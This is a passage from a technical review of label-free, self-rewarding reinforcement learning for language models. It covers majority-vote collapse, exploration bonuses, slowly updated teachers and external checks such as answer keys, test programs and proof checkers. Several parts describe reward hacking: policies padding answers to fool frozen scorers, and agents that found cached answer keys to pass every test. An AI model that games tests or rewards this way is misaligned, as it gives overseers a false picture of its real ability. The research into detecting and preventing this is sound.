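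The theory implies that a β above 0.5 should stop the common push. In simulations with up to 8,192 problems, no run with β at 0.5 or above collapsed, and accuracy stayed near its starting level. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 collapsed with β at 0.5 or above.

But the Transformer's accuracy still fell to about chance. It answered yes and no about equally often, with high confidence, in a pattern that had little to do with the sums. A network has many shared directions, and some push one group of problems towards yes and another towards no. The bonus does not counteract these directions because they leave the overall balance unchanged, so once it had suppressed the strongest direction, another took over. A balanced mix of answers across a batch does not guarantee that the model is still solving the problems. The bonus also relies on the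 correct answers being balanced, which they may not be.

### Local overfitting or a growing common push

Both explanations allow a small set of problems to settle before the model's general behaviour changes much. He and colleagues attribute the danger of a large set to the more widespread weight changes it requires, while Ding attributes it to the problems staying undecided for longer as a push common to all of them grows. Ding's account explains why the answers become identical and why less confident base models tend to fail sooner, but Ding did not test it on a pretrained language model.

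*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured how much an update for one problem changes a model's output on others. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model from the dataset-size experiment, a small update for one problem changed that problem's output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an update for another problem did. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output on the Qwen3 models. Problems in a real language model are thus strongly coupled, but these figures don't show whether the coupling pushes them towards the same answer.

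Early in the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes pointed in nearly unrelated directions across problems and largely cancelled out. Errors from successive steps had slightly more in common than random rewards would produce, and they accumulated a little faster than chance. The errors could be starting to push the model in a common direction, but the runs lasted only 26 steps, too few to show whether this would grow into collapse.

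### An experiment that could separate them

Ding proposes measuring confidence and coupling in a small pretrained model and checking whether they predict the critical number of problems. The test would be useful, but a failed prediction would be hard to interpret because the forecasts were already unreliable in a tiny network.

A more direct test would keep the problems and the amount of training fixed and change only the order. Each run would train on 512 problems for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step, as in the original experiment. Some runs would draw each batch from all 512 problems. Others would split the problems into 16 blocks of 32 and train on each block for 37 or 38 steps before moving to the next. Every problem would get about the same number of updates either way.

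In Ding's model, training in blocks cuts the amplification within each block to one sixteenth, so those runs should be much more stable. If collapse instead depends on the total number of problems the weights must accommodate, both groups should collapse. Because later blocks might also make the model forget earlier ones, experimenters would need to measure KL divergence and accuracy on the same held-out questions in every run, with several seeds.

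A second comparison could test whether the collapse comes from answering habits that apply across problems. It would give the model multiple-choice questions, shuffle the options separately for every rollout, and count votes by the content of the chosen option. Always choosing A would then no longer produce agreement. If such habits cause the collapse, shuffling should delay it compared with a fixed order, even with the same number of problems. Accuracy would still need checking, because a habit such as choosing the longest option would produce agreement even with shuffled options.

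## Trials of remedies that use only the model's own signals

A remedy that brings in no outside information can delay collapse, prevent it, or even move the model from a wrong answer to the right one. Papers tend to describe any of these outcomes as stable training. Most trials lasted a few hundred steps or fewer, which is often too short to tell whether a remedy prevented collapse or only delayed it.

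### Training settings

He and colleagues found that tuning delayed collapse under majority voting but did not prevent it, and they ran the same tests on four confidence rewards. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 delayed collapse considerably for three of them: low entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole answer. With self-certainty, the higher temperature kept the policy spread out but made it less accurate. Larger mini-batches helped with the same three rewards but made almost no difference with self-certainty. A KL penalty did little for any of those three.

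Zhao and colleagues varied the KL penalty for Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. Mathematics scores barely changed, but programming gains depended on the penalty. Qwen2.5-3B scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench with a penalty of 0.005 and 8.1% with none, which is below the untrained model's 9.3%. Doubling the rollouts from 7 to 14 raised MATH-500 accuracy from 61.2% to 64.4%, whereas He and colleagues found that extra rollouts made collapse happen sooner under majority voting. One pass through Intuitor's training set takes only about 59 updates, so these results are weak evidence about long runs.

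### How much exploration is enough

Hwang and Hwang calculate which remedies can prevent collapse on a single problem and how strong they must be in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026). They use "exploration" to mean anything added to the reward or the loss to stop probability from concentrating on one answer. Temperature doesn't count because, in their model, it changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does.

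Their simplest case has n possible answers and rewards each one by the chance that another sample agrees with it. Exploration of strength c pulls the policy towards giving every answer the same probability. If one answer leads with probability M and the others are equal, the two forces balance when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

With ten answers, there are three ranges:

| Exploration strength | Stable policies |
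|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Only collapsed ones, with one dominant answer |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | Both kinds, so the starting policy decides |
| Above 0.28 | Only the policy that gives all ten answers equal probability |

At a strength of 0.20, for example, the forces balance when M is 0.235 or 0.765. A leading answer that starts above 23.5% grows until it reaches 76.5%, and one that starts lower loses its lead completely. Prevention therefore takes the least strength early. Stopping a leading answer at 15% takes a strength of just over 0.14, and stopping one at 30% takes 0.23.

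This type of exploration is a poor remedy in practice, because in this model the policy escapes collapse only by losing all preference between answers. The boundaries also depend on the reward. For the majority vote with ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.36 and 0.77 if the optimiser doesn't divide by the standard deviation. TTRL uses a KL coefficient of 0.001, which is far below both, but the comparison is loose because a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model and not towards equal probabilities.

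### A bonus for rare answers

A better option is to add a bonus for answers that few rollouts give. If N of the G rollouts in a group share an answer, each of them receives an extra

coefficient × −log(N/G)

Near collapse, a typical group has G − 1 rollouts with the leading answer and one with another answer. The vote gives the leading answer an advantage of 1 in reward, and the bonus gives the other answer an advantage of coefficient × log(G − 1). The bonus wins if

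coefficient > 1/log(G − 1)

For G = 16, the threshold coefficient is about 0.37. Suppose 15 rollouts give the answer 10 and one gives 9. With a coefficient of 0.3, each 10 receives a reward of 1.02 and the 9 receives 0.83, so training continues towards collapse. With a coefficient of 0.4, the rewards are 1.03 and 1.11, so the update favours the 9.

This threshold applies if the code adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because the division then rescales both. If the code adds the bonus afterwards, the division enlarges only the vote reward, at least doubling the gap between a rewarded and an unrewarded rollout. Hwang and Hwang calculate that the coefficient must then be two to three times as large for a policy that is still spread out, or 0.94 to 1.07 for groups of 16. Once 15 of 16 rollouts agree, the gap has grown to 4.1, and reversing the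 collapse takes a coefficient of about 1.5. Two projects could report the same bonus and coefficient but get opposite results because their code adds the bonus at different points.

### The trial on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half. Each run lasted 200 steps, or 25 passes through the problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer, and left out problems that were already close to that threshold at the start.

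Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems collapsed. Adding a bonus before the division reduced this to 0–2% with a coefficient of 0.6, slightly above the predicted threshold of 0.51 for groups of eight. Adding the same bonus after the division left 62–77% collapsed. Runs with other coefficients placed the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it, in line with the theory.

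Preventing collapse had a cost:

| Measure | Majority voting | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate scoring model picks one of 32 samples | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The model's pass@1 before training was 35.4%, so adding the bonus eliminated nearly all of the gain from voting. The wider choice of answers would still help someone with a good way to pick among them, but the untrained model scored 60.3% on the last measure, higher than either trained model. On these problems, the bonus prevented much of the damage from training but did not make the training worthwhile.

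### Why the wrong majority still wins

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration of this kind cannot correct a wrong majority. The proof applies to any smooth, noise-free training process that treats all answers alike, meaning that swapping the labels of two answers only swaps what happens to them. If two answers ever have the same probability, training changes both probabilities by the same amount, so they stay equal. A less likely answer would have to become equally likely before it could overtake a more likely one, and it could then never pull ahead, so the order of the answers never changes.

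The result covers entropy bonuses, the bonus for rare answers and smoothing towards equal probabilities. In real training, small groups of votes and weights shared between problems can change the order of the answers, as earlier experiments showed, but these changes don't depend on which answer is correct. A batch-level entropy bonus has the same weakness. The training signal can correct a mistake reliably only if it depends on something that distinguishes the right answer from the popular one.

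### Rewording the question

One candidate is whether an answer survives a change of wording. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, have the model answer the original question 16 times, then reword the question and answer its own version, again 16 times. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two frequencies, p₀ and p₁:

2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁) = average − (difference)²/(4 × average)

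The right-hand side shows that this is an ordinary pooled vote with a penalty for answers that are common under only one wording. In this invented example, the penalty makes the correct answer win although it leads under neither wording:

| Answer | Original wording | New wording | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 60% | 10% | 35% | 17% |
| B (wrong) | 5% | 55% | 30% | 9% |
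| C (correct) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The method can therefore correct a wrong answer only if that answer depends on the question's wording. If the model miscounts factor pairs however the question is phrased, the wrong answer will be equally common both times and will still be chosen. Wang and colleagues assume that rewording a question changes how often wrong answers appear but not how often correct ones do. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that correct answers are more consistent than wrong ones on average.

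The method came first in 28 of 30 comparisons and raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.5% to 91.6%, and no run failed. However, these were test-time runs on the benchmarks' own questions. A small set of questions can make collapse less likely, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method would perform in long training on a large set.

*Co-rewarding* also uses two wordings, but in its first version the majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other. In the example above, rollouts for the original question would earn a reward for answering B, and rollouts for the new wording for answering A. This stops the majority answer to each wording from being reinforced on that wording, but the correct answer gains nothing. Qwen3-32B, which is larger than any of the models being trained, wrote the new wordings, so this version had some outside help.

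The first version remained stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on about 14,000 problems from DAPO, in runs of up to roughly 300 steps. *Co-rewarding* suggests this may be because the MATH questions can be reworded in more varied ways. A model can also pass the check every time by answering 1 to every question, because its answers to both wordings then match.

### A teacher that changes slowly

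The second version of *Co-rewarding* takes the votes from a teacher, which is a running average of the policy's past weights. Each step moves the teacher about 1% of the way towards the current policy at the start of training, and hardly moves it by the end. A shortcut that the policy learns earns no reward until the teacher uses it too.

This version stayed stable on both training sets. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the DAPO problems:

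| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 9.2% |
| Vote on the other wording | 75.9% | 73.8% | 10.6% |
| Slowly updated teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 14.3% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 20.6% |

Training with the teacher gave better results than training with the answer key on the easiest test, but much worse results on the two harder ones. Because the teacher follows the policy, a mistake that persists long enough in the policy will eventually reach the teacher, so in principle this method only delays collapse. Three hundred steps is a little under three passes through the DAPO problems, which is shorter than the roughly four passes that majority voting has lasted with careful tuning alone.

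Freezing the teacher altogether would break the loop, but the teacher would then make the same mistakes at the end of training as at the beginning. With a frozen teacher, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.0% on MATH-500 instead of 80.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 45.0% instead of 49.8%.

### Why a frozen scorer can still be exploited

Zhao and colleagues compared a run that scored answers by the current policy's self-certainty with one that used a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. Around step 100, the policy trained with the frozen scorer began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of each answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The run with the updated scorer stayed stable.

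A frozen copy always scores a given text the same way, but the policy still produces the text. Appending a solved problem adds mostly easily predicted tokens, which raises the average self-certainty just as repetition raises the entropy reward. The optimiser reinforces any such addition that appears in a rollout. A frozen written judge has the same weakness. In Zhou's experiment, it accepted more wrong answers after training than before.

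The frozen teacher in *Co-rewarding* is harder to exploit than a frozen scorer that reads the policy's answers. The teacher votes on its own samples, and code checks only whether the policy's final answer matches the result. The policy can copy the teacher's mistakes, but it can't change the vote through wording or padding.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents exploitation, but their results with larger models give reason to doubt this. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then started an unrelated one, more and more often as training continued, even though the scorer was up to date. They got stable training with a simpler system prompt, a much lower learning rate and 16 rollouts per problem. Jin and colleagues also found that training on self-certainty from an up-to-date scorer shortened answers to programming problems and reduced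 accuracy.

A second comparison concerned how the optimiser uses the score. Direct optimisation changes the weights to maximise self-certainty, making every prediction more confident. With this method, accuracy rose at first, then the model collapsed. The usual policy-gradient method only compares the scores of rollouts in the same group, so a rise in confidence shared by all of them cancels out. This removes the quickest way to inflate the reward, but training can still inflate it more slowly by repeatedly favouring the rollout with the highest confidence score.

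### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Majority voting also removes the variety that later votes would need to correct a mistake. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to preserve that variety with a method called EVOL-RL. Rollouts with the majority answer receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and those with another valid answer receive one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher for reasoning that differs more from the other rollouts, measured by comparing numerical representations of the text. The method also adds an entropy bonus and lets the probability of well-rewarded tokens rise further before clipping applies.

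These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@16 after it:

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% / 30.0% | 67.4% / 89.6% |
| Majority vote | 4.6% / 18.5% | 73.8% / 84.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% / 42.0% | 79.6% / 93.6% |

EVOL-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@16, whereas the bonus in Hwang and Hwang's trial raised one but lowered the other. The two methods reward different things. EVOL-RL mostly encourages new ways of reaching the majority answer, and it never gives a rare answer a higher reward than a common one. Hwang and Hwang also point out that such gains come from tests where majority voting itself raises accuracy. On their deliberately difficult set, it did not raise the accuracy of the majority answer.

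In a run on MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues measured how many of the problems with a wrong majority answer still had at least one correct rollout. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under majority voting and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The problems with wrong majorities were not necessarily the same at both steps. EVOL-RL thus keeps correction possible, but the vote still rewards the wrong answer until something else changes the majority.

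It is less clear which part of the method matters. After training on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. After training on AIME 2024, removing the entropy bonus did more harm. The same additions also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 12.7 points when the reward came from correct answers, so part of their benefit does not depend on self-reward.

### Confident mistakes

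*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on wrong answers that receive too much reward. It measures the error as the average gap between the reward a rollout received and the reward it should have received. In the earlier divisor example, where the wrong answer 10 won the vote, majority voting misjudges seven of eight rollouts, an error of 0.875. Rewarding each answer by its frequency, as EMPO does, reduces the error to 0.59 but still reinforces 10.

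Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic and deliberately corrupted the correct rewards to find out which errors matter most. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from correct ones. Both errors weaken useful updates, but rewarding a wrong answer also reinforces the mistake.

RLER trains several models together and pools their votes. The reward is close to all-or-nothing when confidence in the pooled vote is high, and closer to the answer's frequency when it is low. Training each model on different questions keeps the models from becoming too similar, and the method selects rollouts partly by how much the models disagree. At the end, it merges the models into one.

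Pooling can correct a mistake that only one model makes. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct one 5%, while two others give the correct answer 70% of the time and that wrong one 20%. Pooling gives the correct answer 48% and the wrong one 43%. If all three models give the same wrong answer most often, it still wins after pooling, and models similar enough to merge probably share many of their mistakes. RLER improved on the best self-reward baseline by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers. CREAM similarly relies on disagreement, but between a model and its own previous version, which have even more in common.

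### When no answer has much support

A weak majority can do disproportionate harm under GRPO, because each rollout that gives the leading answer has a larger effect on the policy when fewer rollouts agree on it. If a fraction f of the rollouts earns the reward, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1.3 when f is 37.5% and 2.4 when f is 15%.

In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward the leading answer only if at least 37.5% of the rollouts give it and it leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers with less than 12.5% support and above-average entropy. The entropy condition protects rare answers that the model reached with confidence. The idea is that the model can often recognise a bad answer even when it can't identify the right one.

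The thresholds don't filter out confident mistakes. In the divisor example, the wrong answer has 62.5% of the rollouts and a lead of 37.5 points, so it passes easily. The reward also includes a small term that favors low entropy. When no answer qualifies as either right or wrong, only this term differs between rollouts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales it up to full strength. On those questions, the method is in effect another confidence reward.

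Training lasted 10 episodes on the larger test sets and 80 on AIME. With 32 rollouts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks with the new method, compared with 41.6% with majority voting. Most of the difference comes from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Majority voting peaked at 14.5% there and then deteriorated, while the new method reached 41.6%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 2.8 points. Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse on Minerva with the new method than with voting. The method evidently prevented one serious failure, the 7B model's deterioration on Minerva, at least during the run.

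### Reading the candidates instead of counting them

The model can also choose the pseudo-label by reading its own solutions. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues group the rollouts by final answer, have the model summarise one solution from each group, and ask it which is the most plausible. An answer reached by only one rollout can win, so the method can overturn a wrong majority even if the mistake doesn't depend on the wording. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than with majority voting.

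If the model judges its own candidate solutions by reading them, training would reward solutions that look plausible to it. Song and colleagues found that small models are often no better than chance at picking out their own correct answers. Reading the candidates has a real chance of correcting errors when the model can recognise a correct solution that it rarely writes, but identifying those cases requires known answers or some other outside check.

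## Trials of remedies that bring in an outside check

Outside checks range from a few hundred known answers, used to decide when to stop training, to a program that tests every rollout. More outside information does not always help. In one experiment, known answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, while known answers for a similar number of well-chosen problems prevented most of the damage.

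### What makes a check external

An **external anchor** is a source of information in the training loop whose errors do not change as the policy changes. An answer key may contain a misprint, but the misprint stays the same throughout training, whereas each update changes the next majority vote. One test is whether a finished answer's score could change if the policy's weights changed. It could if the score comes from a vote among current rollouts or a judgment by the current model, but not if it comes from an answer key, a compiler or a frozen judge.

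An anchor can still be wrong, and the policy can learn to write answers that the anchor misjudges, as happened with Zhou's frozen judge. A frozen copy of the starting model also counts as an anchor, but it contains no information that the policy lacked at the start. An anchor is most useful when it stays accurate on the answers the policy learns to write and its mistakes differ from the policy's.

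The table orders the options roughly by how much outside checking they use. The first four rows are based on an assumed single pass through the 17,398 DAPO problems, with eight rollouts per problem.

| Option | What comes from outside | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Accuracy on a small labelled set | A few hundred answers, none used as a reward |
| Partial labelling | Answers to 20% of the training problems | About 3,500 answers |
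| Full answer key | Answers to all the training problems | 17,398 answers |
| Test program or proof checker | A verdict on every rollout | About 139,000 verdicts |
| Unlabelled text | The words that actually come next | Up to trillions of tokens |

### Stopping in time

For early stopping, the developer sets aside some labelled problems, measures accuracy on them at intervals, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. Collapse usually lowers accuracy so much that a few labels are enough to detect it. With 200 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. With 50 problems it is about 7, which would still have been small enough to detect the collapse of the model that ended up answering 1 to every problem. Changes between checkpoints are easier to detect than these standard errors imply, because every checkpoint answers the same problems.

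Stopping early prevents damage but adds nothing to what the model learned before its peak. A comparison in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much improvement this misses. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for two passes through DAPO, with rewards based on either majority votes or the real answers. Their stated objective is the score of the best checkpoint in each run, so their voting results should approximate stopping each run at the ideal moment. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, voting achieved between 58% and 70% of the improvement from real answers. Some of the improvement under either reward is probably better formatting, since these are base models.

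### Training without the wrong votes

To find out what causes the collapse, Wang and colleagues compared each majority answer with the answer key and gave zero weight to every problem on which the vote was wrong. They changed nothing else. Under ordinary voting, the share of correct votes fell steadily, and then accuracy dropped sharply. With those problems given zero weight, training stayed stable. They found the same pattern on logic puzzles and with Phi-4-mini, a model from another family.

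This is good evidence that wrong votes were the main cause of collapse in this setting. A correct vote gives every rollout the same reward as the answer key would, so the masked run was in effect ordinary supervised reinforcement learning on problems the model could mostly solve. The result also fits Ding's account of a push shared by many problems. With the mask, a model drifting towards the answer 1 would stop receiving reward on nearly every problem once that answer won the vote.

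Masking is useful for diagnosis but impractical as a remedy, because it needs the answer to every problem. It also makes the training set smaller. A run that masked the same number of problems at random would show whether this contributed to the stability.

### How much harm one wrong vote does

Some wrong votes mislead training more than others. Wang and colleagues measure this with the **corrective advantage gap**, the distance between the advantages that the answer key would give a group and those that the vote gives it:

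gap = √(sum over rollouts of (advantage from the key − advantage from the vote)²)

For the earlier divisor example, the calculation is:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the key | Squared difference, per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 1.83 |
| 9 (correct) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 9.14 |
| 8 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0.51 |

The squared differences add up to 27.9, so the gap is 5.28. About two thirds of the total comes from the two correct rollouts, which receive a penalty under the vote and would have received a large reward under the key.

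For a group of eight rollouts, the gap is at most 5.66. It reaches that value when every rollout gives either the wrong answer that won the vote or the correct one, because the vote and the key then assign exactly opposite advantages. If the correct answer never appears, the key gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and the gap is 2.83. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, the gap is zero, because neither the vote nor the key would change the policy. A label is therefore most valuable while the model still sometimes finds the right answer, and GRPO cannot use it once the model has settled completely on a wrong one.

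Wang and colleagues also relate the gap to the direction of the weight update. In the simplest case, where the rollouts' gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the cosine of the angle between the vote's update and the key's is 1 − gap²/16. This gives −0.75 for the divisor example, so the vote's update would mostly undo the key's. For real gradients they prove only an upper limit on the cosine, and it weakens quickly as the gradients become more uneven. With a condition number (a measure of that unevenness) of 100, the limit in this example is +0.87. That rules out very little, so the experiments support the score better than the theorem does.

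### A fifth of the labels

Semi-supervised training combines real answers for some problems with pseudo-labels for the rest. Published versions typically start from a fixed labelled set and use it to select or improve the pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version, which buys answers for a random 20% of the problems and uses majority votes for the other 80%. These are the average scores on the six benchmarks, in percent:

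| Source of the reward | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| Random 20% labelled, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% with the largest gaps labelled, votes for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE, 20% labelled | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All labelled | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

The random labels were almost no help when combined with the votes. If half the votes are wrong, labelling a random fifth of the problems corrects only a fifth of the errors, and the rest can still cause the collapse. Training on the labelled problems alone gave better results than adding the votes. A developer with a modest number of labels may therefore do better to use them alone than to combine them carelessly with self-reward.

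Choosing the problems with the largest gaps helped the two bigger models but not the smallest. The effect was far larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out who is lying. After training on votes, the 8B model averaged 9.35%, which was lower than before training. It averaged 10.54% with random labels and 82.94% with labels for the problems with the largest gaps.

Computing the gap requires the label, so the proposed method, CARE, estimates the gap beforehand. Two small neural networks take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the split of the votes. One estimates the chance that the vote is right. The other estimates how many of the rollouts outside the majority are correct. These estimates are enough to calculate an expected gap. For the 4B model, in a batch of 64 problems, CARE relies on the vote for 16, obtains labels for about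 13 and skips 35. It weights the votes it relies on in proportion to their estimated reliability, and the networks continue to train on the labels as they arrive.

CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the distance between voting and full labelling. It also beat the version that selects labels by the true gap, but that comparison is uneven because CARE skips doubtful problems, while the other version trains on their votes. CARE beat most, but not all, of the methods that also discarded those votes. Removing the trusted votes from CARE lowered its scores on mathematics, so well-filtered self-reward contributed something. On the logic puzzles, the setting for the 1.7B model trusted no votes, so the gain came entirely from choosing which problems to label. CARE still matched full labelling there, at 21.02% against 20.85%.

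The budget allows labels for 20% of the problems in each batch, but training on mathematics makes two passes over the data, so labels could cover as many as 40% of the distinct problems.

### Running the code

For some tasks, a computer can check every answer without a human-written answer key. He and colleagues cite Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which the model invents programming tasks and the software runs code to get the correct answers. For example, the model might write a short function and an input. The software runs the function to get the output, then rewards a later attempt to predict that output only if it matches, so the reward doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

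Execution verifies only that a program gave certain outputs for certain inputs, so how much it shows about the program's correctness depends on the tests. For example, a program that is supposed to count a number's divisors but always returns 2 will pass if the tests use only 5, 7 and 11. He et al. argue that a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. That is true of the compiler, but a stronger model may be better at finding the cases the tests leave out.

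A model may also get around the tests. Wahi describes agents that found cached answer keys in their working environment and passed 100% of the tests, when their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi responded by running the agents in sealed environments and planting test cases that they could pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score would expose it.

Self-generated reward can also go wrong in the choice of tasks. According to *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), Absolute Zero rewards the model for proposing a task with one minus the share of attempts that solve it. Execution can show that a task is hard for the model, but not that it is worth learning.

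### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, if the statement requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Automatic translation makes such errors harder to catch. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language, too many for people to check one by one.

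Yang's experiment lets a model write both the requirements and the programs, and uses the Verus verifier to check whether a program meets its requirements. Filters reject malformed requirements and those that are trivially true. A new task joins the training pool only if it is novel and at least one attempted solution verifies. The model earns a reward for proposing a task when exactly one of eight attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

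8p(1 − p)⁷

It peaks at 39% when p is one eighth and is only 3% when p is one half, so the reward favours tasks the model can barely solve.

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, initially solved 0.4% of the main benchmark. At that rate, about 97% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and would give GRPO no training signal. Yang first trained the model on a few demonstrations with help from two larger models, then on its own verified output, which raised the score to 26.6%. Reinforcement learning with the verifier, using the benchmark's requirements as training prompts, raised it to 81.5%. In a separate run that started from the same requirements, accuracy on another benchmark, MBPP, rose from 8.8% to 36.2%.

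Accuracy collapsed in two runs even though the verifier stayed reliable throughout. When Yang trained the model only to write tasks, the tasks became trivial or impossible, and accuracy fell below its starting level by step 400. In another run, which differed in several settings, accuracy rose to 51.3% and then fell to 12%.

The external anchor also did not preserve variety. When the main model attempted each of 74 MBPP tasks 100 times, it solved 30 tasks every time, 40 never, and four some of the time, so its pass@10 was only 1.8 points above its pass@1. An external anchor can prevent a model from earning reward for wrong answers, but repeatedly rewarding right answers still concentrates probability on a few outputs. All these figures come from single runs of one small model.

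### Rewards from ordinary text

Unlabelled text can supply rewards for subjects that have no test program. He et al. list several ways to do this. RPT rewards the model for correctly predicting the next token of a document. RLP has the model reason first, then rewards it for how much the reasoning helped the prediction. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain in log-probability is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. Nemotron-CrossThink converts questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice form, which a program can mark.

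The text anchors the reward because it stays the same however the policy changes. But these rewards measure agreement with what somebody wrote, so if a document contains a common mistake, a model earns reward for predicting it. They also reward only the continuation in the document, even though many others are equally reasonable.

Some methods in the group depend more on the model. DuPO rewards an output if the model can reconstruct the original input from it. The input is fixed, but the model reconstructs it and might learn to hide a copy of the input in its output. He et al. expect text-based rewards to keep providing new information as the amount of text grows. Their survey did not test any of these methods, so it does not show how such rewards behave over long runs.

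### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues tested what they call an external reward on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct.

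The reward was the model's own verdict, and a program that scores expressions against the target was used only to measure how often that verdict was right. One sentence in the paper could be read to mean that the program supplied the reward. If it had, the reward would have matched the truth on 100% of rollouts throughout. Instead, the share that matched fell around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%.

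Under the definition used here, the experiment is therefore better described as self-judging than as an external check. Countdown answers are easier to check than to produce, but the policy did the checking, and its errors could change with every update. In support of the approach, He and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, which also uses self-verification as a reward.

The result is encouraging for self-judging. True accuracy kept rising, and both models did much better than with average log-probability as the reward. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% and passed 80%. However, the base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested, and a calculator would not have this sensitivity to wording.

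The recovery in reward accuracy is also weaker evidence of good judging than it appears. A judge that accepts every expression is right as often as the policy is, so its accuracy improves whenever the policy's does. Such a judge could not have improved the policy, so the actual judge must have distinguished correct expressions from incorrect ones to some extent. Separate acceptance rates for the two would show how well it did so.

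### Letting tests decide first

A mixed design limits what the model can judge. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied one to software agents, which repair faults in a code repository by searching, editing and running tests. Each agent makes eight attempts at a task. An attempt earns 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The current policy then compares two attempts only when both have the same test result.

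Most of the benefit came from having the model rank the failed repairs. Some failed attempts find the right file and make a sensible change, while others achieve nothing, but both score zero on the tests. In the main setting, the model's comparisons add between −0.15 and +0.15 to the reward of a failed attempt and do not change the reward of a successful one, so a failure can never earn more than a success, however badly the model judges.

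That guarantee covers the order of the rewards within a group, but the optimiser determines how strongly they affect training. Suppose all eight attempts fail, one receives +0.15, one receives −0.15 and the rest receive 0. GRPO would divide by the group's small standard deviation, giving advantages of +2 and −2, so the model's opinion would count as much as a real test result. Wu and colleagues used an optimiser that does not divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantages at about ±0.17.

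On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the gains over training with tests alone were small but consistent:

| Model and training steps | Tests only | Tests and self-judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9% in the first of these settings, so the content of the judgments mattered. Judging only the successful attempts gave 32.0%, and judging both groups gave 33.1%. The comparisons added about 20% to training time.

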